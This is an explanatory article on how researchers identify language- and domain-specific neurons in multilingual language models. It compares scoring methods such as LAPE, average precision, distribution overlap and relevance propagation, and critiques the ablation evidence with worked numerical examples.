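# Language-specific and domain-specific neurons in multilingual language models: finding them, switching them off and using them

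## What a neuron is and what switching it off can show

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, switched off 2 percent of the neurons in Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. They chose the neurons most active on Chinese relative to English, Spanish and program code. This raised the model's average error by 8.58 nats per token on Chinese text and 0.013 on English, beyond the effect of switching off the same number of neurons at random. On this logarithmic scale, the increase on Chinese amounts to losing the language.

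Neurons are the smallest working units inside a language model. A language-specific neuron is one that a study has linked to a single language, and a domain-specific neuron is one linked to a kind of content, such as code or medicine. Researchers look for these neurons to learn how one set of parameters can serve dozens of languages. They also hope to use them, for instance, to make a model answer in the right language or to remove an unwanted ability. The basic experiment is simple. Researchers score every neuron, switch off the ones with the highest scores and see which abilities get worse. Interpreting the results is harder, partly because research groups disagree on what counts as a neuron.

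### The feed-forward block

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a vector of numbers for each position in the text. In Llama-2 7B, a 2023 Meta model that many of these studies use, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it. Each layer first adds the output of attention, which moves information between positions, so the vector at "bank" can include information from an earlier "river". The layer then adds the output of the feed-forward block, which works on each position separately and is where most studies look for neurons.

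In its older form the block computes, for an incoming vector x,

FFN(x) = act(xW₁) W₂

The matrix W₁ turns x into a longer list of numbers, the activation function act pushes negative entries to zero or close to it, and W₂ turns the list back into a vector of the original length. Llama, Mistral and most other recent models have a gated version, which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, write as

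FFN(x) = (act(xW₁) ⊗ xW₃) W₂

where ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Neuron j is the j-th entry of the inner list. It owns column j of W₁, column j of W₃ and row j of W₂. The inner list in Llama-2 7B has 11,008 entries and the model has 32 layers, which makes 352,256 neurons.

Suppose that, for some token, column j of W₁ gives 2 and column j of W₃ gives −0.5. The usual activation function, SiLU, turns the 2 into 1.76. The block multiplies 1.76 by −0.5 to get −0.88, then adds −0.88 times row j of W₂ to the residual stream. The rest of the network receives only this product, but Tang and colleagues use the gate output, 1.76, as the neuron's activation and count the neuron as active because that number is above zero. Armstrong and colleagues use the absolute value of the product, 0.88.

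*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares measuring a neuron's activity at the gate output and at the product of that output and the factor from W₃. Gate outputs are positive about a quarter of the time, with a roughly threefold gap between the most and least active languages. Products are positive about half the time in every language, because the factor from W₃ often flips the sign. This leaves little difference between languages for scores based on how often a neuron is above zero. One such score is LAPE (language activation probability entropy), which is low when a neuron fires mainly for one or two languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, intervening at the gate on neurons that LAPE chose there did 22.8 times as much damage to their own language as to the others. When LAPE chose neurons at the product instead, with the intervention still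 at the gate, the ratio was 4.5.

Papers also count neurons differently. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, give Llama-2 7B 1,359,872 neurons, almost four times the figure above. Their count equals the total number of outputs from all seven matrices in each layer, four in attention and three in the feed-forward block, and the same sum reproduces their count for the 13B model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, define a neuron as any single row or column of a parameter matrix, including those in attention. They note that deleting column k of W₃ has the same effect as deleting row k of W₂, so under their definition one entry of the inner list can count more than once. "One percent of the neurons" in Llama-2 7B therefore means about 3,500 units by the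 count above and 13,600 by Kojima and colleagues' count, and some of the 13,600 are outside the feed-forward block.

### Loss and perplexity

The usual measure of damage is loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a real text. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39 nats per token, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, which means that the model's uncertainty was on average equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

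Adding to the loss multiplies the perplexity. An extra 0.013 nats, the English figure from Mistral-7B, makes perplexity 1.3 percent higher, and an extra 8.58 nats makes it about 5,300 times higher. Guessing uniformly at random among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.4 nats, so a model that starts from a loss of 2 and adds 8.58 does slightly worse than random guessing.

Rises in perplexity are hard to compare for the same reason. One extra nat raises a perplexity of 4 to 10.9 and a perplexity of 20 to 54.4, which is the same proportional damage. Armstrong and colleagues compare their average on-target damage, 1.82 to 3.37 nats depending on the model, with the "sub-unit perplexity changes" of Tang and colleagues and conclude that their own effects are substantially larger. The two sets of numbers are in different units, but the conclusion is probably right, since going from a perplexity of 5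 to 6 is only 0.18 nats.

### Ablation and the random control

Ablation means overriding a neuron's activation while the model runs. Zero-ablation sets it to zero for every token. In a gated block, zeroing the gate output has the same effect as zeroing the product, because the neuron contributes nothing either way.

The neuron's activation may rarely be zero, though. It might stay around 2.0 on English and 2.5 on French, for example. Zeroing it removes the 2.0 that later layers receive in both languages, so the resulting damage may have little to do with French. Mean-ablation instead sets the activation to its average over some reference text. With English as the reference, it removes only the extra 0.5 on French. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, did this with neurons that detect German, fixing them at their average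 on English text. The result depends on the reference text and on where the activation is fixed. A neuron fixed at its mean at the gate still passes on a varying number, because the factor from W₃ changes with every token.

Switching off thousands of neurons may do harm whichever ones they are, so a study needs a random control, which switches off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) ran this control on Llama-2 7B, which scores 45.8 percent on MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam. Zeroing the neurons that LAPE picked for English left the score at 45.8, while zeroing random ones lowered it to 42.5. Zeroing those picked by the paper's own method, which ranks neurons by their contribution to the output, lowered it to 34.8. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam, however, zeroing the neurons this method picked for Chinese lowered the score from 34.7 to 33.1, a smaller drop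 than with random neurons, which lowered it to 31.7.

A control should at least match the number of neurons switched off. Zeroing a neuron chosen for being very active on Chinese changes its activation a lot on Chinese text, while zeroing a random neuron usually changes it much less, so the size of the change could explain part of the difference in effect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* checks for this in Llama-3.1-8B by taking random neurons from the same layers and shifting each by as many standard deviations as its chosen counterpart. Loss in the target language rose by 0.013 nats for the random neurons and 1.198 nats for the chosen ones.

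The control behind the Mistral-7B result is weaker. Armstrong and colleagues drew a single random set from the whole network, although their Chinese neurons sit mostly in the final layers. They did exclude the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest average activation from every set, since switching those off hurts all kinds of text. The English figure makes up for much of the weakness in the control. If switching off so many late neurons did general harm, English should have suffered too, but it hardly did.

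### Firing, need and exclusive need

Research on this subject tends to conflate three claims: that a neuron fires mostly for one language, that it is necessary for the model to handle that language, and that it is necessary for nothing else.

Recording activations is enough to show that a neuron fires mostly for one language. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a model built mainly for Tamil, classes a neuron as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations fall in Tamil-script passages. By this test, 44 percent of the model's active neurons are selective, compared with 14 percent in each of three Gemma 4 models from Google and 2.5 percent in a Gemma with random weights. The report states that the measure does not show that a neuron is used exclusively for one language.

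Ablation is needed to show that a model depends on a neuron, because the neuron's firing is a poor guide to this. In Pythia-70M, a very small research model with public snapshots from throughout its training, Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that at some point in training could tell German from English well on their own. Ablating most of these neurons individually made no noticeable difference to the loss in either language. This is partly because many of them were good detectors only briefly, but even the best detector fired for German long before the model came to depend on it. It already separated the two languages well at the 13th snapshot, but ablating it raised German loss by 0.4 percent at the 20th snapshot and by over 10 percent at the 100th.

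Showing that only one language or domain needs certain neurons is much harder, because one has to test everything else too. When Le and Li zeroed their Vietnamese neurons, accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test fell from 37.2 to 22.3 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. In the same run, English accuracy fell by 10.6 points and Chinese by 6.5. Le and Li call such neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive", which seems right. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports a more extreme case, though for individual parameters rather than neurons. Zeroing the parameters that mattered in all three of the languages it studied raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude. Someone who tested only one language could have mistaken these parameters for ones specific to that language.

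By this standard the Mistral-7B result is strong, but the comparison covered only English, Spanish and code. For Chinese and Japanese, Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the neurons they picked were common to both languages, and that ablating either set hurt the other language. The effect of ablation also depends on the language. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that ablating Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models it tested, whereas for English-selective neurons the difference was indistinguishable from zero in 12 of the 17. The English result also changed with how a neuron's importance was scored.

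### Superposition and compensation

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons, which researchers call superposition. This is a general reason to expect neurons to be selective for a feature without being exclusive to it. For example, a block with two neurons can represent three features as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying the block's activations by a feature's pattern and adding the products gives 1 if that feature is present and −0.5 if one of the others is. A cut-off at zero removes the −0.5, so this method works as long as the features seldom occur together. Zeroing the first neuron erases the first feature and reduces the signal for each of the other two from 1 to 0.75. An experimenter would see heavy damage to the first feature and light damage to the others, and might well call the neuron specific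 to the first feature.

Real models seem to contain both neurons dedicated to one feature and neurons shared by several. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows that the Pythia models represent compound words in superposition but also have single neurons that respond to one language or to code. Researchers can try to separate superposed features with auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders.

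An ablation that does no damage can also mislead. If twenty neurons all carry the signal that a text is German, switching off one does almost no damage, but switching off all twenty might be ruinous. The harmless one-by-one ablations in Pythia-70M therefore do not prove that the group had no effect. Later layers may also compensate. They receive a changed residual stream, and if their own output shifts the other way, the damage is smaller than the lost contribution.

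Quirke and colleagues measure the two parts separately. They isolate the neuron's direct effect on the output by ablating it while holding all later layers at their normal activations, then measure the effect that passes through those layers. For their German neuron, both effects raised the loss, so there was no sign of compensation. The larger ablation studies report only the total effect, so it is hard to say how much compensation it includes.

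### Earlier work

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) traces interest in single neurons back before the transformer to recurrent networks, where researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length or sentiment. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ranked the neurons of translation models by how closely they matched neurons in separately trained models. Erasing the top tenth lowered BLEU, a score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom tenth lowered it by 2 to 3. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons in the model BERT tied to facts, such as the capital of Ireland. They scored each neuron by how the probability of the right answer changed as the neuron's activation rose from zero to its normal value.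 Zeroing the four or so top neurons for a fact cut that probability by 29 percent on average, while zeroing neurons chosen only for high activation cut it by 1.5 percent. The current line of work began with three studies in early 2024. In February, Tang and colleagues introduced LAPE and zeroed about 1 percent of the neurons in Llama-2 and other models, and Zhao and colleagues switched off 0.13 percent of the neurons in Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama-2. Vicuna's average score for summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37, compared with 26.7 when random neurons were switched off. In April, Kojima and colleagues instead forced neurons to the values typical of a language. They gave Llama-2 7B English sentences to translate without naming a target language, and holding 2,000 neurons at their Chinese values raised the share of answers in Chinese from 1 to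 76 percent.

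## Scoring neurons by when and how strongly they fire

Most studies find candidate neurons by running the model on text in several languages, recording every neuron's activation and looking for neurons that behave differently on one of the languages. One pass through the text covers all the neurons, whereas switching off the 352,256 neurons of Llama-2 7B one at a time would take a separate run for each. The methods differ mainly in how they reduce each neuron's recorded activations to a single score, and so in which neurons they miss.

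### LAPE step by step

Tang and colleagues ran their models on Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese, with 100 million tokens for each language. For every neuron they computed an activation probability p in each language, which is the share of that language's tokens on which the gate output was above zero. They divided each probability by the neuron's total over all languages, so that the resulting shares q add up to one, and took the entropy of the shares:

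q₁ = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂ + …), and likewise for the other languages

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

Suppose a neuron fires on 60 percent of French tokens, 5 percent of English tokens and 5 percent of Chinese tokens. The probabilities add up to 0.70, so the shares are 0.857, 0.071 and 0.071, and the entropy is about 0.51. A neuron that fires equally often in all three languages has the maximum entropy, ln 3, or 1.10.

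Dividing by the total removes information about how often the neuron fires. A neuron with probabilities of 0.06, 0.005 and 0.005 also has an entropy of 0.51, although it is inactive on 94 percent of French tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's activation probability to exceed a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the activation probabilities of all neurons in all languages, which was 0.515 in Llama-2 70B. From the neurons that pass, they select those with the lowest entropy, up to 1 percent of all neurons in the model, and assign each one to every language in which it exceeds the threshold.

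In Llama-2 70B this gave about 23,000 neurons. English had 836 of them and the other languages had between 4,980 and 6,154 each. These counts total 34,527, so each neuron belongs to about 1.5 languages on average. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. With seven languages, entropy barely distinguishes a neuron specific to one language from a neuron shared by two. A neuron that fires on 60 percent of tokens in one language and 5 percent in the other six has an entropy of 1.23, compared with 1.31 for one that fires on 60 percent in two languages and 5 percent in the other five. The maximum is 1.95.

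The 1 percent is a chosen setting, so it doesn't measure how many neurons are specialized. The procedure always selects the lowest 1 percent of the ranking, and it would return just as many neurons from a model with random weights.

### Rewarding activity as well as specificity

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, wanted to capture neurons that several languages share but not all. They subtract from the entropy a multiple of the neuron's highest activation probability:

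score = LAPE − λ × (highest p)

Neurons with the lowest scores are still selected, so the new term favours neurons that are very active in at least one language. For example, a one-language neuron with probabilities of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.10 has an entropy of 0.76, and a two-language neuron with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 has an entropy of 0.86, so LAPE ranks the one-language neuron first. With λ at 0.341, the scores become 0.58 and 0.53, and the order reverses. If λ were too large, neurons that fire constantly in every language would fill the set, so Zhang and colleagues choose λ automatically to keep those neurons out. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applies their procedure to three models and gets λ values between 0.297 and 0.441.

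Zhang and colleagues then count the languages in which each selected neuron exceeds the 95th percentile. They call the neuron language-specific if it does so in only one language, language-related if in several but not all, and general if in all of them.

In a version of Mistral-7B trained on maths problems in ten languages, English had 46 language-specific and 603 language-related neurons. The other nine languages averaged 613 and 2,006. Zhang and colleagues suggest that English shares its neurons with almost every other language, so they are classed as general. Tang and colleagues had suspected that a language that dominates the training data needs fewer neurons of its own. Both explanations depend on the English count being right, but it may be too low for a simpler reason, the cut-off at zero.

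### What a cut-off at zero misses

If a neuron's gate output always lay between 1 and 2 on English and Chinese and between 4 and 5 on French, a single token would be enough to tell whether the text was French. LAPE would miss this neuron because its gate output is positive on every token in all three languages. Its activation probabilities are therefore all 1, and its entropy is 1.10, the same as for a neuron with no language preference.

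Tang and colleagues tried a variant that uses the average activation instead of the activation probability. For this neuron the averages would be around 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5, which gives an entropy of 0.95, still close to the maximum. Averages can also be negative, and then dividing by their total doesn't give sensible shares. Ablating the neurons that this variant picked for one language also harmed other languages. For instance, ablating the Indonesian neurons harmed Spanish.

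### Average precision

Kojima and colleagues treated each neuron as a classifier and measured how well its activation separates texts in one language from texts in the others. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged the neuron's output over the tokens of each text. For each neuron, they then ranked the 3,000 texts from highest to lowest average output.

Average precision measures how near the top of the list the target-language texts come. Going down the list, one calculates at each French text what share of the texts so far are French, then averages these shares. If there are six texts and the two French ones are in places 1 and 3, the shares are 1 and 2/3 and the average precision is 0.83. With the 3,000 texts, a neuron that puts all the French ones at the top scores 1. A neuron that has nothing to do with French scores about 0.17, because one text in six is French. The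 always-positive neuron from the last example scores 1, since only the order matters.

A neuron whose activation is lower on all 500 French texts than on any other text scores about 0.09, but it separates French from the rest as perfectly as a neuron whose activation is highest on French. Kojima and colleagues therefore keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. The method they adapted, which was for finding neurons tied to individual words, kept only the highest-scoring neurons.

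In some cases, the bottom neurons strongly affected which language a model wrote in. When Kojima and colleagues let BLOOM, a multilingual model (here with 1.7 billion parameters), write without a prompt, 6 percent of its texts were in Chinese. That share fell to 1 percent when they fixed the top 1,000 Chinese neurons at their typical Chinese values, and rose to 89 percent when they fixed the bottom 1,000 instead. The pattern was reversed for German in XGLM, a smaller multilingual model, where 89 percent of texts were in German after fixing the top neurons and 31 percent after fixing the bottom ones.

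Because the score depends only on how the texts rank by activation, a neuron that averages 0.101 on every French text and 0.100 on every other text gets a perfect score, although the difference would hardly affect later layers. The method also returns 2,000 neurons for every language, however many score well. It does penalize neurons that languages share. If a neuron is equally high on French and Spanish texts and low on everything else, the two languages mix at the top of the ranking and the average precision for French is only about 0.5. This may be part of why Kojima and colleagues found so little overlap between languages.

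### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, from September 2026, keeps much more of the recorded data. For each neuron and each of Tang and colleagues' seven languages, it builds a histogram of the gate output over 100,000 Wikipedia tokens. The histogram has 400 bins, spans three standard deviations on either side of the neuron's overall mean, and covers both negative and positive values.

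The method then compares the languages in pairs. The overlap coefficient of two histograms is the area they have in common, calculated by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. If three bins contain 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the English tokens and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 of the French tokens, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. The coefficient ranges from 0 for distributions with nothing in common to 1 for identical distributions.

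The method then splits the languages into two clusters so that the highest overlap between languages in different clusters is as low as possible. Suppose that for some neuron French and Spanish overlap by 0.8, French and Chinese by 0.2, and Spanish and Chinese by 0.3. The best split puts Chinese on its own, because the highest overlap between the clusters is then 0.3, whereas separating French or Spanish would make it 0.8.

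The method selects a neuron if this highest remaining overlap is at or below a threshold (0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B), and assigns the neuron to the smaller cluster. The neuron is single-language if that cluster has one language and multi-language if it has two or three. The threshold is again a percentile, here of the overlaps across all neurons, so this method also selects some neurons in any model.

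In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found 2,972 single-language and 654 multi-language neurons. LAPE picked only 989 of the 2,972. The others include neurons whose activation is positive in every language but stronger in one, negative in every language but at a different level in one, or negative in one language and positive in the rest.

This last kind of neuron seems to explain much of the English shortage. LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English in this model, while the distribution-aware method assigned 188, and 70 percent of those 188 have a negative average on English text. The new English count is close to the method's counts for Vietnamese (199) and Japanese (247), but far below its count for French (780).

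Calling these English neurons is debatable, though. A neuron that is quiet on English and active on six other languages counts as English only because the method assigns it to the smaller cluster, and it could equally be called a neuron for non-English text. Zeroing the 188 neurons raised the loss on English by only 0.011 nats, whereas setting them to their average on the other languages raised it by 1.466 nats. The model's performance on English seems to depend on most of these neurons staying quiet rather than on what they contribute.

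Any number of bins from 50 to 800 gives almost the same neurons, and so do several other measures of the difference in shape between two distributions. Measures that also depend on the size of a shift, such as the Wasserstein distance, give a larger and clearly different set, and the damage from intervening on it is less selective.

### The share score

Armstrong and colleagues use a simpler score that does take account of size. For each neuron they average the absolute value of the gated product over all tokens of a domain. A neuron's share for that domain is its average there divided by the sum of its averages over all domains:

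share for Chinese = average on Chinese / sum of the averages on all domains

Armstrong and colleagues use four domains, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. A neuron that averages 0.9 on Chinese and 0.1 on each of the others has a Chinese share of 0.75. They treat any share above 0.60 as a strong preference.

They first exclude the 0.1 percent of neurons that are most active overall, since those matter to every domain. For each domain, they then take the neurons with the highest shares, up to 2 percent of all neurons in the model.

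This selects more neurons than have a strong preference. In Mistral-7B, 2 percent is 9,175 neurons per domain, but only about 3,850 neurons in the whole model have a share above 0.60 for any of the four domains, so well over half of each set must fall below 0.60. There is also no minimum activity, so a neuron that is barely active on any domain can be selected if one domain accounts for a high share of that small activity. The score also ignores signs, so it cannot distinguish a neuron that averages 0.8 on French from one that averages −0.8.

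The methods give different results in some simple cases. The table shows how each would treat four hypothetical neurons if French and Spanish were among the languages compared.

| Behaviour of the neuron | LAPE | Average precision | Distribution overlap | Share score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on French only | French | French, from the top | French | French |
| Positive everywhere, much higher on French | Missed | French, from the top | French | French, if the gap is large |
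| Slightly negative on French, clearly positive elsewhere | Missed | French, from the bottom | French | Missed |
| Positive on French and Spanish only | Often both | Usually missed | French and Spanish together | Under half for each |

### How the user's choices change the set

Two studies that apply the same formula to the same model can select different neurons, partly because they may measure activations at different points. LAPE loses most of its selectivity when it is computed from the product instead of the gate output. The distribution-aware method, which does not depend on where zero lies, loses less. In Llama-3.1-8B, selecting neurons at the product lowered its ratio of on-target to off-target damage only from 274 to 194.

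The choice of corpus matters because texts differ in more than language. Armstrong and colleagues took their English from Wikipedia, their code from short Python problems, and their Spanish and Chinese from translated sentences, so a neuron that responds to encyclopaedic prose could be mistaken for an English neuron. Kojima and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the same two datasets for all six languages.

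Zhang and colleagues were interested in reasoning, so they scored neurons on answers to maths problems. When they switched to a different set of problems, 80.7 percent of the language-specific neurons and 92.3 percent of the language-related neurons stayed the same. They read this as a sign of stability, but both sets consist of maths word problems, and a switch to news or conversation would presumably change more. The kind of text probably matters more than the amount. If tokens were independent, 100,000 of them would be enough to estimate an activation probability to within about a third of a percentage point.

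The cut-offs determine how many neurons each language gets. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, selected the lowest 1 to 5 percent of neurons by LAPE score. They compared 21 languages and used web text instead of Wikipedia alone. All languages share the same 1 percent, so some can get far more neurons than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 percent is about 4,600 neurons, Tibetan had 1,492 and Chinese 681.

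*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) likewise reports very large sets for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some models and the smallest ones for English. It suggests that the first three languages may need more dedicated neurons, either because they are complex or because the model saw little of them in training. Because the sets differ so much in size, ablating them switches off far more neurons for some languages than for others. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, avoids this by selecting the same number of neurons for each language.

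LAPE applies the same activity threshold to the whole model, but neurons in some layers fire far more than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gate output is positive on 16 percent of tokens in the quietest middle layer and on 48 percent in the last layer. Neurons in the last layer are therefore much more likely to pass the threshold, which could partly explain why LAPE finds so many neurons in late layers. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the distribution-aware method has no such threshold and also finds most of its neurons there.

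The choice of languages may matter most, because all these scores are relative. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs several languages and cannot set an absolute standard for a single language. Suppose a neuron fires on 60 percent of Swedish tokens and on 5 percent of English and of Chinese tokens, which gives an entropy of 0.51. Adding Hindi to the comparison, at 5 percent, raises the entropy to 0.72. Adding Danish instead, at 55 percent, raises it to 0.97. With Danish included, the same neuron ranks as less language-specific than neurons whose language has no close relative in the comparison.

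The number of neurons a method assigns to a language depends on how it treats shared neurons. Gurgurov and colleagues included both Swedish and Danish, and LAPE assigned the same 290 neurons to both, about three quarters of each language's set. If each language-specific neuron could belong to only one language, Swedish would lose those 290 and keep about 90.

Chinese is a similar case. The distribution-aware method found only 27 single-language neurons for Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B, and 232 that Chinese shares with Japanese alone. On those 232, Chinese already differs enough from the other five languages to pass the threshold. Removing Japanese from the list and keeping the same threshold should therefore make nearly all of them single-language Chinese neurons, raising the count from 27 to about 260 without any change to the model.

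## Scoring neurons by their effect on the output

How far a neuron moves the residual stream depends on both its activation and the length of its row of W₂. An activation of 5 with a row of length 0.1 moves the residual stream by 0.5, while an activation of 1 with a row of length 2 moves it by 2. Even a large move may hardly change the next token if later layers barely respond to it. So a neuron could fire on every French token and still have little effect on the model's French output.

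Several scores are meant to estimate a neuron's effect. Those that take little compute measure it at the end of the neuron's own layer, and the others measure the effect on the predicted token.

### The change in a layer's output

Parallel language-specific neuron detection, the method of Zhao and colleagues, scores a neuron by how far the layer's output moves when the neuron is gone:

importance = ‖layer output without the neuron − layer output with it‖

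The bars stand for the length of a vector. In the feed-forward block there is no need to remove neurons one at a time. Without neuron k, the output loses exactly the neuron's gated product h times row k of W₂. Zhao and colleagues use a diagonal mask to separate all these contributions at once, and the score becomes

importance of neuron k = |h| × length of row k of W₂

One run of the model over a text (a forward pass) therefore scores every feed-forward neuron, with no approximation.

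Zhao and colleagues also score columns of the attention matrices, where the shortcut doesn't always work. For the columns that determine where attention goes, they measure the change in the attention weights rather than in the layer's output. This can overrate a column that shifts attention between two positions carrying nearly the same information. Doing it all at once also takes a lot of memory, since a text of 1,000 tokens and a matrix with 4,096 columns produce about four billion numbers per layer.

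A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every text in that language's corpus. This rule gets stricter as the corpus grows. Zhao and colleagues used 180,000 texts for English and 20,000 each for Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If a neuron has an independent 99.99 percent chance of reaching the threshold on each text, it has a 13.5 percent chance of reaching it on all 20,000 and practically no chance of reaching it on all 180,000.

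Some evidence also suggests that a neuron's effect on the output varies a lot from one text to the next. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) estimated each neuron's effect on the answers to individual questions in six tasks, such as addition and logic, and took the top 10 percent for each question. The neurons that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half of a task's questions typically made up only about 4 percent of the top neurons for any one question. Almost no neurons ranked that high on 85 percent of the questions. Scores from a long document should be steadier than scores from a single answer because they are averaged over many tokens, but a rule that requires a neuron to be important on every text probably still favours neurons that are constantly active over neurons that are occasionally decisive.

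The rule does not compare languages, so a neuron that matters for every text in every language counts as specific to all of them. Zhao and colleagues did not exclude such neurons from their main sets. In an appendix, they report that neurons common to all languages make up 0.02 percent of the model's neurons, and they describe one check that left these neurons on. On maths problems in Mistral, average accuracy in languages other than English fell by 8.0 points when the full sets were switched off and by 7.6 points when the common neurons were left on. English accuracy hardly changed in either case. They conclude that the common neurons are not responsible for general reasoning. However, the check left out the attention neurons of the middle layers, and switching off the attention and feed-forward neurons of those layers together had hurt English about as much as the other languages.

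This affects how to interpret the collapse of Vicuna's summaries. The neurons switched off in that test included some also used for English, and the reported results did not cover English. When Zhao and colleagues switched off only neurons not associated with English, and only in the last layers, the summaries got only slightly worse.

### Relevance and its tails

CRANE, the method of Le and Li, follows contributions all the way to the output with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the model's score for an output and divides it among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and so on back through the network. The total stays the same at every layer. In a linear layer, each input i receives

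relevance of i = sum over outputs j of (zᵢⱼ / sum of all contributions to j) × relevance of j

where zᵢⱼ is the input's value times its weight towards output j. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to an output of 4, and that output has a relevance of 4, they receive 6 and −2. These are also the amounts by which the output would fall if one removed each input, so in a purely linear network relevance and the effect of removal are the same.

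LRP needs extra rules for the nonlinear parts of a transformer. Early versions for transformers did not pass relevance through the feed-forward block's activation function. The usual rule now is to pass it through unchanged, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. Where two numbers are multiplied, AttnLRP, the version that Le and Li use, gives half of the relevance to each. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the resulting scores can depend on the order of multiplication. In the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, setting any input to zero removes all 24, but LRP gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two.

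Halving at the gate is fairly harmless for ranking neurons because it affects all of them alike. Attention is a greater worry. You et al. found that in BERT sentiment classifiers, a simpler version of LRP, which treats attention weights as fixed, matched the true effect of removing input words better than AttnLRP did. They did not test single neurons.

Le and Li add up each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text, which gives one number per text, and then compute the kurtosis of these numbers for each language:

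kurtosis = average of (R − mean)⁴ / (standard deviation)⁴

Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron has a relevance of 1 on half of the texts and 0 on the other half, its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible. If it has a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest, its kurtosis is 98. Le and Li normalize the values within each layer and look for neurons whose kurtosis is high in the target language and low in the others.

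They reason that a neuron necessary for a language should have more concentrated or heavier-tailed relevance values for that language. But high kurtosis is weak evidence that a neuron is necessary. A neuron that contributes steadily to every Vietnamese text has low kurtosis, although it may be indispensable, while one that matters for only 1 percent of Vietnamese texts has high kurtosis. If this second neuron also mattered for half of all English texts, its kurtosis would be 98 for Vietnamese and 1 for English, so it would look like a Vietnamese neuron even though it matters fifty times as often in English. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on the scale of the relevance values, so dividing them all by a thousand leaves it unchanged.

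Le and Li use kurtosis only to choose candidate neurons and rely on ablation to show that the model needs them. Ablating their sets did more damage than ablating LAPE's, so kurtosis must pick up something useful, perhaps because specialized neurons stay quiet most of the time. Comparing neurons' average relevance between languages would be a more natural way to measure need. Ablating neurons chosen that way would show how much kurtosis adds.

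### Activation times gradient

A simpler way to reach the output is through gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's activation changes. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all neurons. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, score each neuron by

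score = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the activation and P is the probability of the right answer. If P kept changing at the same rate while the activation fell to zero, this would be exactly the loss in probability from zeroing the neuron.

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and a neuron adds its activation to the log-odds of the right one. Without the neuron, the log-odds are zero and P, the probability of the right token, is 0.5. With an activation of 0.4, P is 0.599 and its gradient with respect to the activation is 0.240, so the score is 0.4 × 0.240 = 0.096. Zeroing the neuron would lower P by 0.099, so the score is a good estimate of the neuron's effect.

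With an activation of 6, P is 0.998 and can hardly rise, so the gradient is only 0.0025. The score is 0.015, but zeroing the neuron would lower P by 0.498. That drop is five times as large as the one from zeroing the neuron with an activation of 0.4, yet the score is less than a sixth as high. The linear estimate is worst when the model gives its answer a probability close to 1, which may be when a neuron is working well.

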